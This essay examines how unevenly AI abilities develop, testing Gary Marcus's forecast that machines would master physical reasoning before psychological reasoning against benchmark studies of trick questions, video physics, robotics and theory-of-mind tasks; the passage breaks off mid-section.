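# Uneven AI progress across physical reasoning, psychological reasoning and pattern recognition

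## The claim that intelligence has several dimensions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across cognitive abilities. Definitions differ in which abilities count and how to combine them, but public discussion tends to treat AGI's arrival as an event with a date. A long-standing objection is that intelligence consists of several abilities, which machines improve on at different speeds, so human-level AI will not arrive on one day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, made this argument briefly in October 2019, in the *Gary Marcus* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

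Fridman asked whether civilisation would one day face a technological singularity, the point at which AI overtakes people and changes their place in the world. Marcus expected the change to be somewhere between gradual and sudden, and to take longer than a day. He said that intelligence is "a multidimensional variable", but that people write as if IQ were one number and machines would displace humanity on the day they reached 262.

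### The argument in steps

Marcus was talking off the cuff, so the argument needs a little reconstruction:

1. Intelligence has separable facets. Marcus named verbal, motor and mathematical intelligence and left the list open.
2. Machines lead people on some facets and trail on others. In 2019 he put them far ahead of most people in mathematics and games, and far behind his five-year-old in understanding language.
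3. The facets depend on different knowledge, and the data or experience that would supply it is easier to get for some than for others.
4. So the facets need not reach the human level together.

Here, a facet of intelligence means a dimension, an ability that testers can measure separately and on which a system can be ahead while behind on others. The best evidence that such dimensions exist is that machines do well at some tasks and badly at others. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone alive but cannot read a word, so in machines, at least, one ability can exist without the other. This is true even though some of Marcus's examples are out of date, especially the one about language.

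It is weaker evidence about everything else. In 2019, mostly different machines led in different abilities. In the same interview, Marcus described AI as a grab bag of techniques, each with its own strengths, and pointed out that the technology behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had made no progress on reading. But a Go program's inability to read is little evidence about a single system that trains on text, pictures and games at once, which might or might not improve on all of them together. The conclusion is also modest, since abilities that "need not" arrive together could still arrive within a year of each other. Marcus's forecast depends on the point about data, which he needs to support a substantial spread of dates.

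### Bottles, people and Facebook

The forecast concerns two abilities. Physical reasoning means working out how everyday objects behave, including what falls, fits, spills, blocks or breaks. Someone uses it when they see an open bottle lying on its side near a laptop and reach for the bottle. Psychological reasoning means working out what people believe, want and feel, and what they will do as a result. Byron Reese, who interviewed Marcus the same year for the podcast Voices in AI, gave the example of a doctor at his favourite restaurant who takes a phone call, looks worried and runs out without paying. Almost anyone can see that the owners will not go to the police, because they know him and he will settle up next time.

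Marcus suggested that machines might make a lot of progress on physical reasoning, such as how keys fit into locks, "long before they do really good psychological reasoning." Later systems have not clearly followed that order. Marcus's reason was that robots can experiment more freely on objects than on people. A robot can repeatedly lift a bottle, try the cap and turn the bottle over to see what happens. But an ethics board would not let a robot pinch Marcus in various ways to learn how he responds to pain, and the company behind it would face lawsuits. He added that people can guess how someone else will react by asking how they would react themselves, a shortcut that robots lack.

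Fridman, playing devil's advocate, countered that human behaviour is easier to capture in digital form than the physical world is, and that Facebook's algorithms already observe and even manipulate people on a scale that nobody could match with physical objects. Pinching is a bad example because physical pain belongs to the physical world. Emotional pain might be much easier to experiment with, and some would say such experiments are already under way.

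Marcus conceded much of this. He agreed that Facebook experiments on people, and recalled reports of a talk in which Mark Zuckerberg described the company as having, more or less, a giant theory of mind. Theory of mind is the part of psychological reasoning in which we attribute beliefs, including false ones, and other mental states to others. We use it to predict that a friend will look for the milk where she left it, even though we have since moved it. But Marcus maintained that a company sees only some parts of human experience through such an interface.

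Marcus and Fridman mean different kinds of access. Marcus means intervention, where a learner changes one thing and watches the result, which is a good way to find out what causes what. Fridman mostly means records, and there are vastly more records about people. An April 2026 article in The Indian Express makes the same point about today's systems, noting that the internet records what people do in the digital world but holds comparatively little about physical events. So the premise that the data needed differ from ability to ability looks safe. Which ability this favours depends on whether a learner can learn enough from records alone.

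The forecast has a further difficulty, which Marcus more or less raised himself when Fridman asked whether the emotional side was hard. He said that parts of it are hard and parts are not, and that the same goes for the physical side. Checking whether a robot fits under a table requires comparing two heights, while Jenga, the game of pulling blocks out of a tower, requires much finer data. It is easy to build in the facts that people have goals and dislike losing, but it is hard to know which goals a given person has, and people get frustrated for many different reasons. Each "dimension" therefore covers a wide range of problems, and the easy problems in one may be solved well before the hard problems in the other. The forecast's wording adds to the difficulty because it compares "a lot of progress" on physical reasoning with "really good" psychological reasoning. The second is a higher standard,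 so a machine could meet the forecast without being any better at reasoning about objects than about people.

### Common sense as a shared bottleneck

The forecast is also in tension with something Marcus had said a minute earlier. He said machines lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge about things and people that usually goes unstated, such as that bottles hold water, that people drink it when they are thirsty, and that they would rather not dehydrate. He called this a rate-limiting step for many abilities, a term from chemistry for the slowest stage of a reaction, which limits the speed of the whole. His main example was reading. To follow a story, a reader may need to see that a character did something because the water was running out, and the same applies to films. He thought that with a good store of common sense in a form that machines could use, "many things would accelerate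 relatively quickly".

If he is right about that, a good part of intelligence would arrive together, because abilities that depend on the same missing ingredient should start to improve at about the same time. This is closer to the single-day picture than one would expect from the talk of dimensions. Marcus leaned the same way later in the interview, when Fridman read out a list of challenges for deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large data sets) from one of Marcus's own papers and asked which mattered most. The list included data efficiency, causal reasoning and transfer from one task to another. Marcus declined to choose because "they go together a lot", although some might be solved independently. His remedy for most of them was to give the machine a proper model of everyday phenomena, so that it understands how the thread on a bottle cap fits the thread on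 the bottle, instead of only registering that caps and bottles tend to occur together.

Gary Marcus told Lex Fridman that common sense has several parts, including physical and psychological knowledge. *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, divides it further. According to the book, some common sense suits the classical tools of AI, which work with explicit symbols and logic. For example, a bottle is a vessel, and a vessel with a hole loses its contents, so a bottle should not have a hole. Other parts do not suit those tools at all, such as knowing why a cheese grater has its handle on top and how to hold the cheese against it.

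This reduces the tension but doesn't remove it. If the bottleneck has parts and the physical part is solved first, progress will speed up on abilities that need only physical knowledge. Abilities that also need psychological knowledge, such as following a film, will take longer. On Marcus's assumptions, a machine should be good with locks and bottle caps well before it can follow a novel. His position therefore implies that abilities arrive in clusters, each made up of abilities that depend on the same knowledge. How large the clusters are is an empirical question that the interview doesn't settle.

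### Pattern recognition and the meaning of "general"

Pattern recognition means assigning an input to a category or regularity learned from many examples, as when a phone app names a dog's breed from a snapshot. It is not part of the exchange about bottles and people, but Marcus discusses it in other interviews, usually as something current AI is good at. On Voices in AI he contrasted labelling a picture when people have already labelled many similar ones, which big data sets are good for, with tackling a problem nobody has seen before from very little data, which people are good at. Some years later he told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that generative AI works for pattern recognition but not for everyday formal reasoning about the world. The comparison of all three abilities therefore combines remarks he made on different occasions.

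Marcus nevertheless told Fridman that AGI was going to come, that there was no argument in principle against it, and that 500 years was probably enough. On Voices in AI he said that he was a critic only of what people were doing at the time. He disliked the phrase "human-level" and preferred to speak of general intelligence, because he saw no reason for a machine to copy people's terrible memories or their tendency to favour arguments that suit them.

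Marcus used "general" to mean the ability to apply what one learns in one domain to another. For example, an ordinary adult can follow a bank robbery in one film and a couple's fertility treatment in the next. He contrasted this with a program that has trained on five million games of Go and needs another five million before it can play on a rectangular board, a change that a good human player would adapt to with little trouble. Fridman raised the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that human intelligence is very narrow and not general at all. Marcus agreed that there are limits to what people can understand, but he thought it was wordplay to use "narrow" for both those limits and the Go program.

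### Moravec, the general factor and the word "jagged"

The observation that machines do well at tasks people find hard and badly at tasks people find easy is much older than this interview. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) noted that it is fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His later essay *The Universal Robot* describes the shock of the early 1970s, when research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned could keep pace with first-year university students. Even the best programs that controlled a robot arm needed hours to find a few blocks and lift them off a table, and many attempts failed.

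Moravec argued that perception and movement feel effortless because natural selection has shaped them for a very long time, while abstract thought feels hard because it is recent. This explanation does not support Marcus's forecast. Judging other people's motives is also an ancient skill, so on Moravec's account both abilities in the forecast should be difficult for machines, and there is no obvious reason to expect faster progress in one than in the other.

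Researchers disagree about how much Moravec's paradox explains. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) defends a mild version, in which a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but algorithms did not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, and that it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. If so, the paradox cannot predict which tasks will be easy for AI next. Marcus's argument survives this objection because it needs only the mild version, which implies that AI may still be late to acquire an ability people find easy.

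Psychologists have their own long debate about one number or many. When a large group of people take a varied set of tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and a single statistical variable, the general factor, accounts for much of that correlation. This makes an IQ score a more reasonable summary of a person than Marcus's joke about 262 allows. The same kind of data also supports distinct abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which takes its name from three psychologists, arranges them in layers, with many narrow skills at the bottom and broad abilities above them, such as reasoning with unfamiliar material, acquired knowledge and processing speed. Most versions put the general factor at the top. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, count about ten to twenty top-level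 categories in leading frameworks of this sort. They consider that a convenient number for describing AI, since fewer might hide important peaks and dips and more would be unwieldy. (Marcus co-authored an AGI score in 2025 that uses this map of abilities.)

However, these correlations come from people and may not hold for machines. In *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one skill can often predict similar skills in humans, but not in AI.

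The current term for this unevenness is "jagged intelligence". Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits it to Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI. Karpathy posted it on 25 July 2024 to describe language models that solve complex mathematical problems but get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed. Three minutes later, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, replied that he and his co-authors had already written of a "jagged frontier", and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across the phrase. It appears in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on AI and the productivity of knowledge workers. The 2023 phrase describes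 tasks, some of which are within AI's reach while others of apparently similar difficulty are not, whereas Karpathy's describes the AI system itself.

Morris and colleagues have since tied the word "jagged" to a human baseline, meaning the scores of a stated group of people on the same tests. No person is equally good at everything, so they compare a model's scores with the group's typical pattern rather than with equal scores on every test. A model is jagged only to the extent that its highs and lows differ from that pattern.

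## Everyday physical reasoning

Marcus expected machines to get good at physical reasoning well before they got good at reasoning about people. Whether that has happened depends largely on the test, because researchers use "physical reasoning" to mean three different abilities: answering written questions about objects, judging or predicting events in a video, and moving real objects with a robot.

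A system can answer written questions about physical situations, judge videos of them, or handle objects without being able to do the other two. The writer of a question about a table and a narrow doorway has already picked out the relevant facts, so a program can answer without being able to see. A video test shows the scene but requires only a judgment about it. A robot picking up a cup has to see it, predict what will happen when its gripper closes, and then close the gripper accurately enough to lift the cup. Some systems cannot attempt all three tasks. Meta's video model V-JEPA, for example, does not accept text, so it cannot answer written questions.

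### Walking to the repair shop

In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis published some short stories in MIT Technology Review with endings generated by GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 continued that you would have to remove the door, and that since you had a table saw, you could cut the door in half and take away the top half, which would not help get the table through. GPT-3 was a program for continuing text, so an odd continuation is not quite the same as a wrong answer. Companies have since trained chatbots specifically to answer questions, but the chatbots still get some equally simple questions wrong.

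The best-known example is a question about taking a car somewhere nearby. Metz reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. In February 2026, a version about a car wash spread across social media. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that when the company Opper AI tried the question on 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

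The short distance seems to mislead them. Walking is the right advice for most errands 50 metres away, and the question states the distance, while the need to bring the car is only implied. Li and colleagues tested this on seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. In every model, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the car as indispensable would have a flat curve, recommending driving at every distance. Six of the seven switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right, but mainly because it had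 little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away.

A wrong answer could mean that the chatbot lacks the physical knowledge that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. It could also mean that the chatbot misjudged what the person wants, which is closer to psychological reasoning, or that it had the relevant fact and didn't apply it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) sorts the wrong answers by type. About 70 per cent treat the question purely as one about distance. About 10 per cent mention that the car must be at the car wash but recommend walking anyway. One of these added, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive".

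The wording around the question also affects accuracy more than one would expect if models lacked the knowledge to answer it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving in all 20 trials when the prompt contained only a short reasoning template. When the same template was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model got between 0 and 30 per cent right.

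Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 similar traps, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and added numbers to prompt a calculation. Of 12 models, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases, and eight scored below 30 per cent. These figures exaggerate the everyday problem, because the researchers kept the items that made models fail. When the distracting task was removed, models could often produce the missing fact, and the researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge already. That is plausible, but this follow-up concerned cases where a model had already identified the trap and gone along with the request anyway, so it is weaker evidence about the many answers that never mentioned a problem.

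Right answers can also be ambiguous, because a model that has learned to recommend driving whenever someone asks "walk or drive?" will pass the car-wash test without considering the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the best answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but it still chose the cautious option in 18 per cent of trials where the requirement had been removed. Human raters made that mistake about 10 per cent of the time. Nine of the ten models were worse than the raters at changing their answer when the facts changed, although the comparison slightly favours people because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions.

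Li and colleagues tested the model versions available in July 2026 and found that most hidden requirements no longer caused much trouble, but that models still often missed cases where a particular object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 got only 47 per cent of those cases right. The average model correctly recommended driving 46 per cent of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Neither this test nor the one by Wu and colleagues included GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026. A correct answer from it to the original question would not prove much, because the question has circulated widely online since February.

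### Possible and impossible clips

Video tests avoid some of these problems with wording. Many borrow a method from research on infants called violation of expectation. Babies cannot answer questions, so to test whether a baby knows that a hidden toy still exists, a psychologist shows the baby one event that obeys the laws of physics and one that breaks them, and times how long the baby looks at each. A longer look at the impossible event suggests that the baby did not expect it.

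Tests for machines usually use pairs of matched clips, one physically possible and one impossible, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses two such pairs in each scene. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, so rolling straight through is impossible. If there is no brick, the ball should roll straight on, so swerving is impossible. A system that simply favours straight paths gains nothing overall, because rolling straight is right in one pair and wrong in the other. The scenes also hide objects for a while, behind an obstacle or by moving the camera away, so the viewer has to remember what was there.

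*IntPhys 2* covers four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. Meta released it in June 2025 with two tests made up of questions about videos.

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili et al., 2025) introduces MVPBench, which has about 55,000 multiple-choice examples. Each is paired with another that has a nearly identical video and the same question but the opposite answer. A system scores only if it gets both right, so one that ignores the video and answers from the wording of the question will give the same answer twice and score nothing.

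*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on real footage from head-mounted cameras, mostly of sport, cooking and bicycle repair. Some questions are about what happened, and others are about what will happen next, what could have happened instead or what steps would achieve a goal. Each has five possible answers, and the system must choose correctly twice, the second time with the wrong answers reworded and all five in a new order. The researchers removed the questions that a language model could answer both times without seeing the video, about 39 per cent of the total. The test also includes questions about why people do things and about common patterns in their behaviour, so it does not measure physical reasoning alone.

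| Test | Guessing | People | Best model in Meta's 2025 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 (hidden-answer clips) | 50% | 92.4% | 56.4% (V-JEPA 2) |
| MVPBench | 25% | 92.9% | 40.2% (best open model) |
| CausalVQA | about 4% | 84.8% | 61.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The percentages can't be compared directly because guessing earns different scores on different tests. A score of 61.7 per cent is far above chance where guessing earns about 4 per cent, whereas 56.4 per cent on the 344 hidden-answer clips of IntPhys 2 is barely distinguishable from guessing. The models are also old. Gemini 2.5 Flash is several generations behind, so the gap on CausalVQA may well have shrunk.

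### Predicting words and predicting video

Two very different kinds of system produced these scores. Gemini and GPT-4o are language models with vision added. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and *IntPhys 2* tested them by asking whether a clip was plausible.

V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2 learn from video without any text. During training, the network predicts an abstract numerical description of a missing part of a video, which lets it ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. VideoMAE, another video model, has to predict the missing pixels instead.

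Since such models cannot answer questions, Quentin Garrido and colleagues proposed in early 2025 to measure something like a baby's surprise. The model receives the beginning of a short video and predicts the rest. The researchers then measure how far the prediction differs from what comes next, and call the size of this error "surprise". If this error is larger for the clip where the ball passes through the brick than for the matching possible clip, the model has distinguished the two.

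On the original IntPhys test, which has simpler scenes, V-JEPA scored 98.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4. This suggested that watching video taught a model something about objects that reading did not. The advantage nearly disappeared on the main set of the harder *IntPhys 2*, where V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.6. Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the reason, because objects stay out of sight for longer in the new scenes. V-JEPA 2 also did worse than the first V-JEPA on the old test, scoring 87.2 per cent.

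Results from 2026 are much higher, but most of them measure something different. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, known as probes, to judge whether a clip was possible from the internal activity of already trained video models. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. VideoMAE reached 73.9 per cent on *IntPhys 2* and V-JEPA 2 reached 66.0, with large variation between training runs. On a part of MVPBench that the researchers turned into a choice between plausible and implausible, V-JEPA reached 95.0 per cent.

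A probe trains on labelled examples of what it has to detect, so a high score shows that the video model contains the information, but not whether the model uses it to predict what comes next. The probes also need clips with public answers, whereas Meta keeps the answers to its hardest *IntPhys 2* clips private and scores submissions itself, as Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* explains. The 2026 figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 56.4 per cent. They do weaken the case for V-JEPA's way of learning in particular, since a model that fills in pixels did at least as well on *IntPhys 2*.

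The highest figure for *IntPhys 2* comes from *GEOPHYS* (2026), which combines several video models and picks out the impossible clip in a matched pair 93.3 per cent of the time. The human raters judged clips one at a time, which is harder than comparing two. *GEOPHYS* also adds models one by one according to how much each helps, which can tailor the combination to the test. Different models did best on different principles, so even the small set of facts that infants seem to learn early may not behave as one ability in machines.

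### Poor sight or poor reasoning

The systems may reason well enough about objects but perceive them poorly. This is a serious concern for the language-based models, which receive a handful of still frames instead of continuous video. Gemini's interface took one frame per second, and a ball can get past a brick between two frames. Bordes and colleagues therefore slowed the clips down and gave models up to 120 frames, but most models did worse with more frames. This suggests that missing frames are unlikely to be the whole explanation, although for a model that handles long inputs poorly, the extra length could cancel out the benefit of the extra detail.

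*CausalVQA* allows another check, because its descriptive questions require a system to see what happened but not to reason much about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 76.0 per cent of these right and 53.5 per cent of the rest, a drop of more than 22 points, while people's scores dropped by about 9 points. Gemini's drop was also larger on questions that people find easy, where it scored 81.0 per cent when describing events and 55.5 per cent when anticipating them, while people scored about 95 per cent on both.

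Foss and colleagues attribute this to a gap in reasoning, which is probably part of the explanation, but their set-up also made anticipation harder in ways that have little to do with physics. Gemini saw only ten frames from each clip, and the clips lasted 25 seconds on average. Ten stills usually show that somebody is climbing a wall, but they may miss the small shift of weight that signals the next move. The researchers had also switched off the model's extended reasoning, or "thinking", which may have hurt performance most on the questions that needed it.

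A more direct test is to help the model see and check whether its answers improve. *PhysMind* (2026) does this with Physion++, a set of simulated scenes. Paired trials put the objects in the same places but differ in a hidden property, such as friction, so they end differently. To get both right, a viewer has to work out the property from how the objects moved earlier. GPT-5.5 got both right in about 22 per cent of pairs, no better than guessing. For several other models, the researchers then coloured the two important objects throughout the clip to make clear which ones to follow. Three of these models' scores hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash improved modestly overall, and by 28 points on pairs involving a platform with varying friction.

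Finding the objects was therefore not the main obstacle for those three models. They could still have trouble seeing how quickly something slows down, which is the sign of friction, and a coloured outline does not help much with that. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point to a different problem in *QuantiPhy*. They asked vision-language models more than 3,300 questions about videos, each with a numerical answer, and found that the models relied more on prior knowledge of the world than on the video. Better perception would not fix this problem, which is like estimating the speed of a particular ball from how fast balls usually go.

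*IntPhys 2* itself offers some evidence about the video-prediction models. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World* (2026) uses very simple probes on V-JEPA 2. The probes identified which of four visual appearances a scene had about 98 per cent of the time, but told possible events from impossible ones only about 58 per cent of the time. The paper warns against treating the two figures as measures of knowledge on the same scale, and Punzo and colleagues recovered more physical information with more flexible probes. Still, the gap is roughly what one would expect if the model registers how a scene looks far more readily than whether its events make sense.

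Poor visual perception explains some of the low scores, probably more for the language-based models than for the others, but models still fall short in experiments that try to correct for it. These experiments also cannot cleanly separate perception from physical reasoning. A system that fails to notice a ball slowing down has made a perceptual mistake, but people notice such things partly because they know they matter.

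### Acting on objects

The division matters less for robots, because a robot that drops a cup has failed whatever the cause. Robots also show that a model's judgement of a video is weak evidence of how well it can act. Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025 and also trained a version of it on about 62 hours of video from robot arms to predict the effects of the arm's movements. For each task, the system received a picture of the desired result, compared the predicted outcomes of many possible movements, made the one predicted to come closest to the picture, and then planned again. Meta reported that, in laboratories not included in the training data, the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

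V-JEPA 2 belongs to the same family of models that scored 56.4 per cent at telling possible from impossible clips. The two results are compatible because the tasks require different abilities. To move a cup, the system needs good predictions over only a second or two, while the cup is visible, and it can correct itself along the way. *IntPhys 2* tests models on objects that have been out of sight for a while and gives them no chance to correct themselves. The robot result also bears on the disagreement between Marcus and Fridman about records and experiments. V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from other people's videos and needed comparatively little robot data to act. If machines had to learn about objects by handling them, one would expect it to do worse.

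Language-based models can now act in the physical world too, though slowly. In *DrivingBench* (2026), four of them tried to steer a real Toyota Corolla round a course marked with cones, by looking at images and sending commands. GPT-6 Astra drifted over the cones halfway round on its first attempt. On its second, it finished the course and parked in the right zone, using 24 commands to cover about 135 metres in 5 minutes 22 seconds, less than a third of normal walking pace. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 9, 10 and 45 per cent of the course in its three attempts, and the car sometimes stood still while the model worked out its next command. The other two models never got past about 15 metres in six attempts.

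Eleven attempts with one finish is a small sample, and the same model's two runs were very different. The finish does show that a general-purpose model can turn visual input into workable movements. But driving round cones mainly requires judging distances and steering. It involves no gripping, lifting or pouring, and the car is supposed to avoid touching anything, so the result is weak evidence of whether the same model could open a bottle.

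## Reasoning about other people's minds

Marcus expected psychological reasoning to take machines longer. Researchers have tested machines on it mostly with stories that psychologists wrote for small children. In the classic story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box while Sally is away. The test is to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

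In one version of what psychologists call a false-belief task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box without Sally knowing. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, and a child who answers "the box" has gone by where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, children develop the ability to pass this kind of task between the ages of four and six. In another version, a crayon box holds sweets, and the child has to say what someone who has never opened it will expect to find inside.

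A correct answer is decent evidence of theory of mind in a child, who has probably never heard the story before. A language model has very likely read many versions of it, with the answer. Even a new story may not help much, because a crude rule often gives the right answer: whoever left the room will look in the old place. So a correct answer shows that the model can predict Sally's behaviour in this kind of story, but not how it does so. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers on theory of mind in machines and finds that most of the work uses false-belief tests like this one.

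### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

The best-known dispute about these tests concerns models that are now old. Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent, comparable to children of three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, comparable to six-year-olds. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and Kosinski suggested that the ability was a by-product of learning language. Text is full of people who believe, want and misunderstand things, so a program that predicts text will do better if it keeps track of who thinks what.

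Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023). He made small changes to Kosinski's stories and gave them to GPT-3.5, the best model in the original study. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted, with 99 per cent probability, that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate.

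GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent when the bag was transparent, and 98 per cent when Sam could not read. It gave 97 per cent when a friend whom Sam believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87 per cent when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John would think the cat was in the basket, but it also gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark would think so, even though Mark had moved it. This mistake is the most informative, because a program would make it if it had only learned that people in such stories are wrong about where things are.

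The results also depended on which question was asked and on the spacing of the prompt. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 did better when asked which food Sam was delighted to have found, and favoured popcorn. Ullman first reported a mistake there too, but traced it to an accidental double space in his prompt. Since an extra space can change what the model predicts about Sam, its correct answers aren't very reassuring either.

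Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. A machine that answers a hundred sums like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table, so nobody should conclude that it is 99 per cent of the way to multiplication. The comparison works only if the altered stories are as easy as the originals for anyone who can reason about other people's minds, which Ullman assumed.

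Kosinski then made his test much harder in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). To each task he added three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn task, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. Kosinski also reversed every story by swapping the contents and the label. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the 40 tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent.

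GPT-3.5 did badly on Kosinski's own controls, so there is little left to dispute about it. GPT-4's score of 75 per cent is more impressive than it looks, because a task counted as solved only if the model answered every prompt in it correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have answered about 98 per cent of individual prompts correctly, but errors probably cluster in some tasks, which would make the true figure lower. The comparison with six-year-olds is looser, because it comes from earlier studies in which children did not take this all-or-nothing test.

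Some of the failures may have little to do with reasoning about minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That inference requires knowledge of transparent materials as well as of people, so tests of psychological reasoning also measure some physical reasoning. This makes it harder to say which of Marcus's two abilities is ahead.

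### Comparing models with adults

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested 1,907 people across all their experiments, whereas Kosinski and Ullman did not test any people themselves. The main comparison used five kinds of test, and about 50 people took each one. The researchers also ran every test 15 times, in separate chats, on each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta. For the tests that were already public, they wrote additional items with the same logic, in case the originals were in the models' training data.

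People and models all scored nearly perfectly on false-belief tests, including LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model overall. GPT-4 scored higher than people on tests of recognising irony, understanding hints (such as "It's a bit hot in here" from someone who wants the window open), and explaining characters' behaviour in stories that involve things like misdirection.

GPT-4 scored below people only on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. The expected answer was no. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every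 story right. They concluded that it could work out what Lisa thought but was too cautious to commit to an answer, possibly because OpenAI had trained it not to assert things without evidence.

LLaMA2-70B beat people on the same test, almost certainly because it tended to say that the speaker didn't know, which was always the right answer. To check for this, Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of six stories, in which the remark suggested the speaker knew, suggested they didn't, or gave no clue. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same whether the story implied knowledge or gave no clue, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one.

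The study also undermines Ullman's assumption about the altered stories. The researchers tested GPT models and 757 people on similar alterations. The models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Perhaps some participants were skimming, since this was a paid online study. But a familiar story can evidently mislead people too, and people certainly have theory of mind. Failing on an altered story is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks theory of mind than it seemed in 2023.

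Strachan and colleagues suggest that false-belief stories are hard for people because they have to suppress their own view of where the object is. A language model may have no such view, so it could pass without doing what makes the task difficult for a child.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

In ordinary life, people use their idea of what someone believes to guess what that person will do or to decide whether to blame them, and seldom ask about the belief itself. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord et al., 2024) tests whether models also use beliefs to make these predictions and judgements. In a typical two-sentence story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must then say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

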